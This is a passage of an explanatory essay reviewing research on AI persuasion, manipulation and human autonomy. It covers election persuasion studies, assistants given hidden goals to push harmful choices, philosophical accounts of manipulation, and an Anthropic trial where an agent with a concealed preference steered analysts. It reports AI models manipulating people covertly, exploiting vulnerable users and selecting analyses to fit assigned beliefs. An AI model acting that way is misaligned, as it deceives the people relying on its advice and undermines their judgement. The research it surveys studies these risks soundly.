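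The errors themselves don't seem to persuade people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, its accuracy fell but its persuasiveness did not rise. The errors more likely arise because a model pushed to produce many supporting facts runs out of good ones. Training Llama models to imitate successful conversations partly avoided the trade-off between accuracy and persuasiveness, making them about 5 percentage points more accurate but no more persuasive.

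But errors don't seem to make a chatbot less persuasive either. In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with changes of mind. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up. Listeners' reactions therefore give a persuader little reason to be careful. Instructions to be truthful may not be enough to prevent errors. According to Nature Asia (2025), the political communication researchers Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, commenting on the election experiments, warned that models can spread inaccuracies unevenly even when told to stick to the truth, because they have more information about some subjects than others.

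### Does it help to know the person?

Many people fear that AI will be persuasive because it has personal information about them. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro et al., 2025) found evidence for this in an experiment with 900 people. Each participant debated another person or GPT-4 online for ten minutes on a question such as whether students should wear school uniforms. In half the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

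When GPT-4 had the six facts, the odds that a participant came to agree more with their opponent's side were 81% higher than with a human opponent who didn't have them. Leaving out ties, this means GPT-4 was more persuasive than the human 64% of the time (odds of 1.81 to 1 are 1.81 chances out of 2.81), not that it persuaded 64% of participants. Without the facts, the odds were 22% higher with GPT-4 than with a human, a difference that could have been due to chance. Having the facts didn't make human opponents more persuasive.

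In the much larger 2025 experiments, personal information added only 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, or about 5%. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models each participant's starting opinion and reasons for it. They trained others on conversations labelled with nine further details, such as age and political party. No method added more than 1 point.

The two studies differ in several ways that could explain their disagreement, including how much the chatbot could write. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate. A chatbot with so little space can make only a few arguments, and information about a person's age and politics may help it choose them. A chatbot that makes 25 claims can include an argument that suits the person without that information. This explanation is plausible but untested. An experiment could test it by giving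 the same chatbot the same personal information and varying only the length of its replies.

The participants' task was also different. Salvi and colleagues randomly assigned people a side to defend, while people in the British experiments discussed an issue without having to defend an assigned position. After most debates in the Salvi study, people tended to agree more with the side they had just defended, and only GPT-4 with personal information overcame this tendency.

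Chance may also have played a part. Salvi and colleagues had 150 debates in each of their main conditions, and the gain from giving GPT-4 the six facts was barely significant (p = 0.04). Small studies that find a significant effect often overestimate its size. The British estimate is far more precise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64 points.

Other studies give mixed evidence on whether tailoring messages to people makes them more persuasive. Matz and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found that people rated AI-written messages as more persuasive when the messages matched their political ideology, and were willing to donate slightly more to politicians who used matched messages. However, *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (2025) notes that people can like a message without changing their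 minds. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, measured persuasion on controversial issues in the United States and found no clear advantage for tailored messages over a generic one.

Together, these results suggest that a chatbot's power to change political opinions comes mostly from what it can say about the issue, and much less from information about the listener collected beforehand. But a chatbot without that information can still adapt to what the listener writes. If she says she worries about the cost of a policy, it can talk about costs. The British experiments therefore show that advance information adds little to what a conversation reveals, but they don't rule out that adapting to a person makes a chatbot more persuasive.

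None of these studies tested a detailed model built from years of someone's purchases and messages. Such a model might not predict that person's choices very well, since digital twins built from hundreds of personal answers did little better than those built from a few demographic facts. It could still help a persuader decide whom to approach and when. In the simulations of training on user approval, the model being trained used profiles to find the 2% of users who would reward harmful advice. A persuader that chose its targets this way could do great harm even if it used the same arguments on everyone.

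### From beliefs to decisions

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI assistant could get people to make bad choices, which is different from changing their opinion of a policy. The 233 participants were given imaginary situations in which some chose between products and others decided how to handle an emotional problem, such as a conflict. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones, such as an unnecessarily elaborate product or a response like self-blame. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI assistant, and rated them again.

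One assistant tried to help, another had the hidden goal of promoting a harmful option, and a third had the same kind of goal plus a list of psychological tactics. In the financial situations, people switched to a harmful option in about 60% of cases with either of the two manipulative assistants. The figure for the helpful assistant is 28.3% in the paper's results section but 35.8% in its abstract, so the difference is at least 24 percentage points. In the emotional situations, the rates were about 42% with the manipulative assistants and 13% with the helpful one.

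Most participants considered the manipulative assistants helpful. In the financial situations, 13% of those with the simpler manipulative assistant mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 29% of those whose assistant had the list of tactics. The tactics seem to have made the manipulation more noticeable without leading more people to switch.

Sabour and colleagues measured whether manipulation succeeds, but they had instructed two of the assistants to attempt it. Their results don't show how often an assistant would manipulate people without such an instruction. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind separately measured the frequency of manipulative behaviour, which they call "propensity", and its success, which they call "efficacy".

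The nine experiments involved 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, who made choices about public policies, investments or food supplements. Some talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal such as getting them to put more money in a risky fund. In one version, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics. In the other, they gave it the goal but no instruction to manipulate, and told it not to deceive. A comparison group read cards that also favoured one side.

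To measure propensity, the researchers had another language model search the policy conversations for eight tactics, such as appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies when the tested model had instructions to use them, and in 8.8% when the tested model had only the goal. To measure efficacy, the researchers checked whether people's views became stronger or switched sides, and whether people would act on those views, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

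The version that gave more than three times as many manipulative replies was not consistently more successful. On public policy, both versions changed people's views more than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two versions. In the investment task, instructions to manipulate helped the model strengthen views people already held but not reverse opposing ones. The instructions made more difference in the supplement task, where only the version that had them got significantly more people to switch than the cards did. Results in India differed from those in the UK and the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a model tested in one country may behave or succeed differently in another.

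The efficacy measure counts every change of mind, including those produced by honest arguments. Part of the advantage over the cards may also come from conversation itself, since people in the 2025 experiments changed their minds more after a chat than after reading a message. Manipulation therefore may not have caused every change. Still, the results show that counting suspicious phrases would be a poor way to measure how much a model influences people. In the study by Sabour and colleagues, an assistant with a hidden goal was nearly as effective without the list of tactics. An assistant that earns a commission on one product could do harm by calmly recommending it and leaving out the alternatives.

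### Shopping

There is less evidence on purchases than on politics. Nobody in Sabour and colleagues' study spent any money. Akbulut and colleagues came closer to a real purchase by letting people believe they could use part of their bonus to invest in the funds they had discussed or to get a trial of the supplement they had chosen. Both versions of Gemini, one of which had manipulative instructions, made people more likely to invest the money. In the supplement task, the version with manipulative instructions changed which product people preferred, but neither version significantly affected whether they would pay for a trial. A shop that measured only stated preferences could therefore overestimate its assistant's effect on sales.

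Hackenburg and colleagues cite *Commercial persuasion in AI-mediated conversations* by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) as evidence that AI can persuade people to buy things. The most informative experiment would take place in a working shop, where researchers could randomly give customers an assistant with or without a hidden reason to promote certain products, then record what they bought with their own money, how much they paid and how many items they returned. The returns would help to distinguish customers who liked what they bought from those who later regretted it.

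Such an experiment could also separate the effect of the conversation from the effect of the product list. A shopping assistant usually decides which products a customer sees, as well as what to tell her about them. The persuasion experiments fix the issue or the options in advance, so they can't measure the effect of this agenda control.

### From the laboratory to society

Researchers paid people to take part in these experiments, whereas a voter at home can ignore a political chatbot or close it after one message. This is probably the most important reason not to apply the results directly to elections. In reply, Hackenburg and colleagues noted in 2025 that their participants could leave after two turns for the same pay but stayed for seven on average. That suggests people found the conversations interesting once they had started, but it doesn't show that they would start one without payment.

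An AI could be more effective per conversation than a human and still have less influence overall if it reaches fewer voters, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a campaign uses an AI to hold one conversation each with a tenth of all voters, and each conversation has the effect the AI had in the 2026 experiments. Average opinion among all voters would move by about 1.3 points on the 100-point scale immediately afterwards, and by about 0.2 points after several months. A campaign that reached half of all voters with an average human persuader would move average opinion by 3.7 points at first.

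The effect could still matter in an election even though it fades. A campaign needs people to hold an opinion on polling day, so it could schedule the conversations for the week before. It could also talk to the same person repeatedly. Nobody knows whether that would maintain the effect, increase it or bore people, because the experiments that followed people over time didn't test it.

In most of the experiments, people heard only one side. Real voters also hear from opponents, friends and the news, and two equally good chatbots on opposite sides might largely cancel each other out. The debaters' results suggest that if only one campaign had such a chatbot, its opponents would be at a disadvantage even with excellent human advocates. But no participant in those experiments talked to both an AI and a debater on opposite sides of the same issue, so the experiments don't show what happens when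 people hear a good reply after a persuasive conversation.

Participants had also chosen to take part, and people who avoid such studies may respond differently. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that the AI's lead over human persuaders was significant in 45 of the 49 groups they examined. Among people who started out opposed, 48% ended up supporting the AI's side, compared with 24% to 34% for the various human persuaders. Outside an experiment, however, people who oppose a candidate are probably the least likely to start a conversation with that candidate's chatbot.

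Warning people about AI persuasion may not help much. Participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia, and they were still persuaded. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. A label that showed who was paying for the message, or what it was meant to achieve, might work better than one that only identified it as AI-generated.

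Getting people's attention is also less of an obstacle when they go to a chatbot for their own reasons. Hundreds of millions of people use one every week, and some of them ask about politics. A person who asks an assistant to help her choose a mattress wants to hear about the products and may buy one within minutes. A persuasive effect that fades quickly would be more likely to change her decision than that of a voter who hears from a campaign months before an election.

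## When does influence by an AI system violate autonomy?

The persuasion experiments measured how much people's views changed, which doesn't show whether anyone wronged them. A doctor who explains a clinical trial may change a patient's mind more than a fake countdown clock changes a shopper's, yet only the clock seems to violate autonomy. To explain the difference, philosophers ask what autonomy requires. They usually divide the requirements that concern a person's own mind into competence and authenticity. Competence means having the abilities needed to govern oneself. Authenticity, as in Prunkl's account, means that a person's desires and values are really her own. Some philosophers add requirements about the person's surroundings, such as worthwhile options and respect from other people.

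### Competence

A competent person can reason, reflect on what she wants, resist at least some impulses and get the information she needs. Influence can violate her autonomy by undermining any of these abilities. A false claim about a mattress misinforms her, and an app that sends her offers at two in the morning takes advantage of her weaker self-control at that hour.

Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, treat competence as a threshold. An adult who has enough of it has the full right to run her own life, even if someone else would run it better. By this standard, an assistant that predicts her needs better than she does gains no authority over her. Laitinen and Sahlgren also base the right on potential ability. Otherwise, people whose upbringing stopped them from learning to decide for themselves would have no autonomy to violate and no grounds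 for complaint. By the same reasoning, if a child's apps do all his choosing, their makers could wrong him by leaving his ability to decide undeveloped, even if every choice suited him.

### Authenticity

Harry Frankfurt, in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), pointed out that people have desires about their desires. He compared two drug addicts who both want the drug. The unwilling addict doesn't want that desire to move him to act, so when he takes the drug, he acts on a desire he rejects. The willing addict is content to act on his desire for the drug. On accounts of autonomy that build on this idea, a desire is a person's own if she endorses being moved by it.

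In one sense, a recommender violates autonomy if it strengthens a desire that the user would rather not act on. *Consumer Choice and Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (André, Carmon and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a smoker who is trying to quit. An algorithm that has only her purchase records will keep reminding her of cigarettes, because the records show her preference but not her metapreference, her wish not to have that preference.

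Relying on endorsement is a problem because influence can produce it too. In the earlier example, a recommender turned Bob into a believer in conspiracy theories, and he is now glad to watch videos about them. Gerald Dworkin, who proposed a similar account in the 1970s, therefore required the reflection behind an endorsement to be free from manipulation and deception. In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), he put more weight on the capacity to examine one's desires and then accept or change them. A feed could damage that capacity by leaving its user no time to reflect on her desires, even if she never disowned any of them.

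In *The Politics of Persons* (2009), John Christman asks whether a person would feel alienated from a desire if she reflected, without distortion, on how it arose. Bob passes a test of endorsement, but he may fail Christman's if he would be appalled to learn that a program had picked his videos to collect clicks. However, Bob would reflect with the beliefs he now holds, and perhaps with facts supplied by the same feed, so anyone applying the test has to decide how much distortion invalidates it.

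A lack of options can also shape desires. The philosopher Jon Elster illustrated this with the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides he doesn't want them. A listener whose music app never plays opera might similarly lose interest in it. Philosophers disagree about whether such adaptation always reduces autonomy. Everyone adapts to some limits, and doing so can be wise, as when a man of forty stops hoping to become a professional footballer.

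### Options and other people

Joseph Raz argues in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that autonomy requires an adequate range of options, as well as mental abilities and independence from coercion and manipulation. He imagines a man who has fallen into a pit and will spend the rest of his life there. The man can choose whether to sleep now or later, and whether to scratch his left ear. Even if his mind is sound, he isn't leading an autonomous life, because he has nothing important to decide.

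For Raz, autonomy depends more on the variety of options than on their number. *Sugar, Taxes, & Choice* illustrates Dworkin's similar view that more choice need not mean more autonomy. If a supermarket adds a hundred brands of biscuit and a shopper keeps buying her usual brand out of habit, the new brands only make hers harder to find. An app that hid the new brands would do little to reduce her autonomy, whereas an app that hid every job outside her home town would reduce it a great deal, even if it still listed thousands of jobs.

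On relational accounts, autonomy also depends on how other people treat a person. Laitinen and Sahlgren hold that recognition from others and self-respect are both part of what makes someone autonomous. If people keep treating a woman as unable to decide, she may come to believe it. An AI assistant that corrected every small choice she made might have the same effect, even if no single correction led to a bad choice. Laitinen and Sahlgren argue that there are norms for how such systems ought to be, and that designers and users have a duty to meet them. They don't think the assistant itself would disrespect her, because a program is not a moral agent and has no duties.

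How serious a violation is depends on what is at stake. Laitinen and Sahlgren take an example from the philosopher Charles Taylor, in which a red light stops a driver without really violating her autonomy, while an obstacle to practising her religion is a grave matter. Similarly, a program that influences how she votes is a more serious matter than one that picks background music.

### Which influences are manipulative?

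Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, Autonomy, and Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence that targets and exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions. The program in the two-square game fits this definition well because it used hidden rewards to exploit players' habits. The requirement of secrecy explains why people who discover they were manipulated often feel they were made fools of. But this requirement seems to exclude some ordinary cases of manipulation. A mother who says "after all I've done for you" is using guilt openly, and the son who gives in may know exactly what she is doing.

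A definition that requires only exploiting a weakness, not secrecy, covers both the mother and a chatbot whose user knows it is flattering them. But it is hard to decide what counts as a weakness. Compassion makes people easier to influence, but it is hardly a defect, and a charity that shows donors a photograph of a hungry child may be giving them a good reason to help.

Michael Klenk proposes a different test in *(Online) manipulation: sometimes hidden, always careless* (2022). On his account, a manipulator tries to influence someone but doesn't choose his method in order to show her the reasons she has. Even a person who says only true things is manipulating her if he says them merely because they work.

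Klenk's account helps with a problem that André and colleagues raise. People often distinguish a nudge from manipulation by the intent behind it, but an algorithm has no intent. A bank that uses machine learning to find promising customers may prey on vulnerable people without anyone having planned it. For Klenk, this is still manipulation, because the bank set out to influence customers and didn't care whether its method helped them see their reasons. But his definition also covers much ordinary advertising, since an advertiser who plays cheerful music isn't trying to reveal reasons either. Calling something manipulation therefore no longer implies that it is seriously wrong.

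### Nudges that keep changing

A cafeteria that nudges customers toward fruit by putting it at the front shows everyone the same counter, and customers who notice the arrangement can reach past the fruit or object. Karen Yeung argued in *'Hypernudge'* (2017) that nudges built on large amounts of personal data are different because a system adapts them to each person and keeps updating them. She describes three flows of information, in which the system adjusts what a person sees in response to their latest behaviour, returns data about them to the designer, who may reuse it for other purposes, and makes further adjustments based on trends across the population.

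If a shopper ignores a discount, an app that works this way might next tell her that three of her friends have bought the product, and then try again on payday. She can't compare her screen with a standard one, because there isn't one, and a defence she learned last month may no longer work. The company also knows far more about her than she knows about it.

Yeung's argument shows that nudges that update are harder to notice, criticise and resist than fixed ones. It doesn't show that they always work better, and the experiments on political persuasion found only small gains from tailoring. Updating can also serve the user. A savings reminder that stops once she has reached her goal respects her wishes better than one that continues.

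### Three invented cases

These accounts largely agree about fake countdown clocks. They disagree more about the following cases.

Ana watches football videos. Her feed gradually shows her more chess videos, because the system has learned that viewers like her watch longer once they take up a hobby. A year later, she plays chess every day and is glad she does.

Ben asks a chatbot which mattress to buy, and it recommends one made by the company that pays for the chatbot. Everything it tells him is true and relevant, and it mentions the mattress's main drawback. The only mention of the sponsorship is in the terms of service, which Ben hasn't read.

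Chloe asks an assistant for a hotel. It finds 200, hides 160 that it predicts she would reject, and shows her the other 40 without mentioning the rest. We assume for now that it is right about all 160.

| Account | Ana's chess | Ben's mattress | Chloe's hotels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement (Frankfurt) | No violation | No violation if he endorses his wish to buy it | No violation |
| History (Christman) | Violation if she would disown the taste on learning how it arose | Violation if he would disown the choice on learning about the sponsor | No violation if she would accept the filter |
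| Range of options (Raz) | No violation if she still has varied things to watch and do | No violation, since he can buy elsewhere | No violation, since 40 varied hotels are enough |
| Relational | Depends on whether she has a say in what the feed aims at | Violation if the company denies him a fair chance to judge | Depends on whether she can see and change the filter |
| Hidden influence that exploits weakness (Susser and colleagues) | Manipulation only if the feed exploits a weakness, such as boredom | Manipulation if silence about the sponsor exploits his trust | No manipulation, since it exploits nothing |
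| Carelessness (Klenk) | Manipulation | Manipulation if the company chose the arguments only because they sell | Depends on why the assistant hides hotels |

Views of Ana's case differ on whether to look at her present attitude or at how she came to have it. Under Christman's test, the feed did not necessarily violate her autonomy. Many people take up hobbies by accident and don't mind, and Ana might not mind learning how she took up chess, though she might also feel used. On Klenk's view, the company manipulated her even if she doesn't mind, because it chose the videos to keep her watching and not to show her any reason to play chess.

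The same system would have led Ana to gambling if gambling videos had kept her watching longer, so the company took a risk with her tastes without asking her. It may deserve criticism for this even though she gained a hobby she loves and has nothing to regret.

In Ben's case, a clear notice about the sponsor would remove the hidden influence that Susser and colleagues object to, but it wouldn't be enough to decide the case on Klenk's account. A chatbot trained only to sell might use honest arguments because they sell best, but it would have used dishonest ones if those had sold better. Another company might reject misleading arguments even when they would increase sales. The two chatbots could send Ben the same words, and Klenk's account would still condemn only the one trained purely to sell. This is hard to accept as a judgement about Ben's autonomy, because both chatbots gave him the same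 reasons. It makes more sense as a judgement about which company he can trust next time.

Chloe is like a man in one of John Locke's examples. While he is asleep, someone carries him into a room with a person he has been longing to see, and locks the door. When he wakes, he gladly stays, so he stays voluntarily even though he isn't free to leave and doesn't know it. Chloe also chooses willingly, from fewer hotels than she realises, and she would not have booked any of the missing ones.

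Real assistants make mistakes. If each prediction has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the assistant has about an 80% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁶⁰) of hiding at least one hotel she would have considered. She would probably never discover the mistake, and the assistant would probably get no evidence of it, because she can't book a hotel she hasn't seen. Even hotels she would reject can be informative. If she saw that everything near the sea cost twice her budget, she might raise the budget or pick another town. A notice such as "160 hotels hidden", with a button to show them, would solve most of these problems with little inconvenience to anyone.

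### Is there any choice without influence?

Influence alone does not destroy autonomy. If it did, nobody would have any, because parents, friends, schools and advertisements shape everyone's desires, and every web page has to put something first.

None of the accounts above requires freedom from influence, though. Frankfurt allows a desire to come from anywhere if the person endorses it, and Christman asks only how she would regard its history. A list of hotels must have some order, but a company can choose whether to sort it by price or by the commission it earns. Ana's feed also differs from a friend who loves chess, because she can ask the friend why he keeps mentioning it, and she influences him in return.

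The objection does show that there is no sharp line. A feed that mentions chess once a week and one that shows only chess both influence her. The accounts include reasons to treat the two feeds differently, but no threshold at which influence becomes a violation.

### Prediction and defiance

A person can be both predictable and autonomous. Ana's friends may be certain that she would refuse a bribe, because they know she is honest, and her refusal would be a good example of an autonomous act. Unpredictability alone doesn't make a choice autonomous. Laitinen and Sahlgren note that Kant thought an arbitrary choice, made without considered reasons, was a failure of autonomy.

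Many people nevertheless dislike being predictable. Bartholomew (2026), in *What we lose when AI does our shopping*, describes a study in which people booking travel learned that their choices were predictable, then deliberately chose trips that didn't match their stated preferences. Bartholomew interprets this as a way of reasserting independence, but gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the effect, so it is hard to judge how common the reaction is.

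André and colleagues describe in more detail a similar experiment by the marketing researcher Rom Schrift and colleagues. People who believed a computer program could predict their choices from their measured preferences chose options they liked less. Those who believed the program could determine how consistent their choices were with those preferences kept to their favourites. Believing that the program could predict them also had no such effect when people ranked the options instead of choosing one.

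The two descriptions of the program differ more in wording than in substance, and neither gives it any control over the person. The experiment is therefore evidence about people's sense of autonomy, which Laitinen and Sahlgren distinguish from autonomy itself and consider fallible. Research by the marketing professor Joe Alba and colleagues, reported in *Why better choices depend on 'libertarian paternalism'* (2017), found that people keep a strong sense of autonomy despite advances in neuroscience and genetics that raise doubts about free will. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Consumer Autonomy Violations and the Coming AI Backlash*, Schrift and three other researchers suggest that companies can reassure customers through their choice of words, for example by inviting them to deepen their expertise. A company that changed only its wording could make customers feel more autonomous while tracking them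 as before.

Defying an AI system's prediction or advice also doesn't guarantee independence. If a traveller books a worse trip just to prove a prediction wrong, the prediction has still determined her choice. *Reactance to Recommendations* reports four studies in which unsolicited advice that contradicted people's first impressions led them to do the opposite on purpose. A hotel that expected this reaction could recommend a cheap room to get a customer to book an expensive one.

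Defiance can still be sensible. A company that knows which trip a traveller wants may charge her more for it, so she has reason to become harder to predict. She then goes against her preferences about trips because she also prefers not to be easy to exploit.

### Can a manipulated person still be autonomous?

Sarah Buss argues in *Valuing Autonomy and Respecting Persons* (2005) that manipulation and deception often leave people's self-government intact. The target still deliberates and decides, even though the manipulator influences what she decides. Buss also denies that an autonomous person would always reject such influence. Courtship, for example, involves plenty of charm and concealment, and many people are glad of it. If Buss is right, any wrong in manipulation must come from something other than a loss of autonomy.

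Ben seems to support her. He heard the arguments, considered the drawback and made up his mind. One reply is that a person can have an ability without being able to use it on a given occasion. Ben can still govern himself, but the company's silence prevented him from weighing a fact he would have considered important. Courtship is also a poor comparison, because both people usually expect some performance and can respond in kind, whereas Ben thinks he is getting advice.

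Buss's argument is useful even to someone who accepts this reply. A critic can object that the company withheld a fact Ben was entitled to, or that Ben paid too much, without having to prove that Ben lost control of his decision. Both objections are easier to establish than whether his decision was autonomous.

### Help with one's own aims

AI can also strengthen autonomy. Prunkl points out that it can help people think through complicated decisions and overcome biases, for instance in medicine. The philosopher Daniel Dennett treats autonomy as self-control. On that view, according to *Human autonomy with AI in the loop* (2025), a recommender can increase a person's self-control by filtering information for her, or it can act as a remote control that reduces her freedom. John Danaher doubts that people have to lose their autonomy by using AI assistants.

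Some people buy small packets of unhealthy snacks to keep themselves from overeating, even though large ones are cheaper. Schrift et al. suggest that an algorithm could recognise such customers and offer them help with eating better, which they could accept, refuse or put off.

The same prediction would let a shop offer a customer crisps at the hour when she usually gives in. So whether the system strengthens her autonomy depends on whose aim it serves. It is more likely to serve hers if she sets it herself and can change it. She may also want to drop it, like Derek, the unhappy poet in the earlier example.

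A system can limit people by serving their current tastes too well. André and colleagues note that personality and tastes go on changing through adulthood. Recommendations based on past choices might slow this change, because they make people less likely to come across anything unusual. This matters even if the recommendations are not manipulative on any account, because a user who never encounters anything new has less to draw on when working out what she values.

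### Satisfaction and consent as evidence

Users' happiness and their agreement to a company's terms are not strong evidence of autonomy, though the company might cite both in response to all these worries. In the experiments above, most participants who talked to an assistant with a harmful hidden goal considered it helpful. The influence can also produce the satisfaction, as it does for Bob.

People don't always notice when an outcome isn't the one they chose. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, asked participants which of two faces was more attractive, then sometimes used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected. Participants detected no more than a third of the swaps. When they chose between the same faces again, they were more likely to pick the face they had originally rejected. Believing that they had chosen it seems to have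 made them like it more. If something similar happens with a recommended product, the buyer's later satisfaction is weak evidence that she would have chosen it unaided.

People can also be more satisfied when they have less autonomy. André and colleagues describe interviews with parents whose babies had died in intensive care. In France, doctors decided whether to end life-sustaining treatment, while in the United States the parents had to decide. The French parents reported less distress and coped better with their grief, even though they had less control over the decision and some of them wished they had been more involved.

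Consent has different weaknesses. Ben clicked "agree" on terms he hadn't read, so his agreement shows very little about what he accepts. If the system keeps changing in the way Yeung describes, even a careful reader can't agree in January to a method it first uses in June.

But treating satisfaction and consent as worthless would be paternalistic. Somebody else would have to decide which of Ana's tastes are truly hers, and an outsider who calls a taste artificial may just dislike it. People also often know how they make their choices. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues ran five studies in which people chose between options that differed in several ways, as rental homes do, and then reported how they had decided. The researchers compared these reports with a computational model of each person's choices. Accuracy varied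 considerably, but many people were highly accurate, and more so than a sample of decision scientists had predicted. This is a good reason to listen when a buyer says that price mattered most to her, but a weaker reason to trust her account of why price came to matter, which the studies did not test.

An observer can use Bayes' rule to take Ana's word seriously without treating it as proof. Suppose the observer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that her taste for chess is authentic, in Christman's sense. If 90% of people with authentic tastes and 80% of people with inauthentic ones say they are happy with them, her saying so raises the probability only to 53%. Now suppose the company explains how the feed chose her videos and gives her a month with a feed that she controls. If 80% of people with authentic tastes would still say they were happy with them after that, but only 30% of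 people with inauthentic ones would, the same answer raises the probability from 50% to 73%. The percentages are invented, but they show why it is better to improve the conditions under which people answer than to ignore what they say.

On Frankfurt's account, this calculation is mistaken because Ana's endorsement makes the desire her own, rather than being evidence that it is. Even if he is right, her answer can't show that the company was right to run the same system on other people, some of whom it may have led to gambling.

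## Do people still make their own judgements when they work with an AI agent?

Like a buyer's claim that a choice was her own, a professional's claim that she made her own decisions while working with an AI agent is useful but imperfect evidence. She usually has the final say, but the agent suggests methods, writes code and explains the results, so she may find it hard to tell afterwards which decisions were hers. Three researchers at Anthropic found a way to measure the agent's influence without relying on the professional's memory.

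### An agent with a hidden preference

Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin recruited 61 analysts with experience in causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to establish cause and effect. Fifty worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and 11 chose to work without an agent. Anthropic published the results on 27 October 2026, according to The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*.

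Each analyst advised a fictional farmers' cooperative on whether to expand or end a programme that gave farms advice. This involved four choices of method, each with two reasonable options: how to measure productivity, what comparison to make, which farms to include and how to weight the data. For example, an analyst could measure productivity as harvest per hectare or harvest per unit of cost. If a farm spends 10% more and harvests 6% more from the same land, its productivity has risen by the first measure and fallen by the second.

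A coin toss decided which options the agent would favour, and the analysts didn't know it had a preference. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, the researchers told the agent to argue for its side without misrepresenting the data, and to change its position if the evidence went against it. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* reports rates of 92% for the measure of productivity, 90% for the weighting, 82% for the comparison and 81% for which farms to include.

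### Why the coin toss matters

Many tests of over-reliance have an AI system give wrong answers and count how many people accept them. That wouldn't work here, because neither option was wrong. Agreement alone would not show influence either. If 80% of analysts already prefer harvest per hectare and the agent always recommends it, analysts will agree with the agent 80% of the time even if they all ignore it.

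When a coin toss decides the recommendation, the agent recommends harvest per hectare to half the analysts, 80% of whom would have chosen it anyway, and harvest per unit of cost to the other half, 20% of whom would have chosen it anyway. If the recommendations have no effect, the expected agreement with the agent is 50% (0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20%). This holds whatever the analysts' own preferences are, so the rise to 86% must come from the agent. On average, analysts were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative (2 × 86 − 100).

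Some analysts had stated a preference before the agent made its case. They switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them and 6% of the time when it agreed. Because chance decided whether the agent would agree, this difference shows that the agent influenced people who already had a preference, not only those who had no opinion.

Several choices between defensible methods can together change a study's conclusion. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents analysed the same data after researchers had assigned them opposing beliefs. On questions from political science, public health, psychology and biology, the agents reported different and often opposite conclusions. After trying several analyses, they tended to select the ones that fitted their assigned beliefs.

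In Anthropic's trial, the effect on the final advice was smaller. When the agent favoured expanding the programme, 54% of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it opposed expansion. By then the analysts had numerical results and a threshold of 3–4% that the rise in productivity had to meet. This left less room for the agent's arguments to sway them, although the agent may already have affected the numbers through the choice of methods.

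The evidence for this smaller effect is also weak. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports p-values of 0.037 for a simple comparison of the final recommendations and 0.069 for the main analysis, which adjusted for the analysts' characteristics. Both come from one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the expected direction. Two-tailed tests would roughly double both values, leaving them above the usual 0.05 threshold.

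### Whose decision was it?

In a closing questionnaire, 52% of respondents said the final recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's. Yet the agent had influenced them about as much as it had influenced those who gave it more of the credit. When explaining their choices, 77% of analysts used at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% said where the arguments came from. Analysts who followed the agent closely were about as confident in their conclusions as the others.

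An analyst who repeats an agent's argument without crediting it may have understood it and made it her own, as people do with arguments from books and colleagues. The missing credit is weak evidence that she stopped thinking. But it is a practical problem for anyone who reads her report, because a manager who asks three analysts for independent opinions may get one agent's opinion three times without knowing it.

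People can also fail to notice how well an agent serves them, because they can't easily judge a deal without seeing what they might have got otherwise. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* describes an experiment in which Claude agents bargained on people's behalf. People represented by a weaker model, Haiku, got worse prices than those represented by a stronger one, Opus, but the two groups rated the fairness of their deals almost the same (4.06 and 4.05). Of 28 people who had both models in different rounds, 11 preferred the round with the weaker one.

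The trial with analysts was limited to a single invented task, as UA.News' *Analysts chose the AI's position in 86% of cases* notes, and no real farm depended on the result. The researchers also deliberately made the agent's preferences strong. In ordinary work, an agent may have weaker preferences between methods, or set out the case for both. The trial also can't show whether the analysts would have followed bad advice, since both options were sound.

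Anthropic was also studying its own product. The company had little obvious reason to exaggerate the main result, which is unflattering to it, but it did choose the task, the instructions and the measures. A replication by researchers with no stake in Claude, using agents from several companies, would be more convincing.

### Persuasion, effort or trust

An analyst might adopt an agent's method for at least three reasons. The agent's arguments may convince her, she may want to save effort, or she may reasonably trust an adviser that is good at this kind of work. The trial has some evidence for each explanation. The last column of the table gives a change to the experiment that should reduce agreement if that explanation is right.

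| Explanation | Evidence from the trial | A change that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Analysts repeated the agent's arguments and often gave up views they had stated | The agent names its preferred option without giving reasons |
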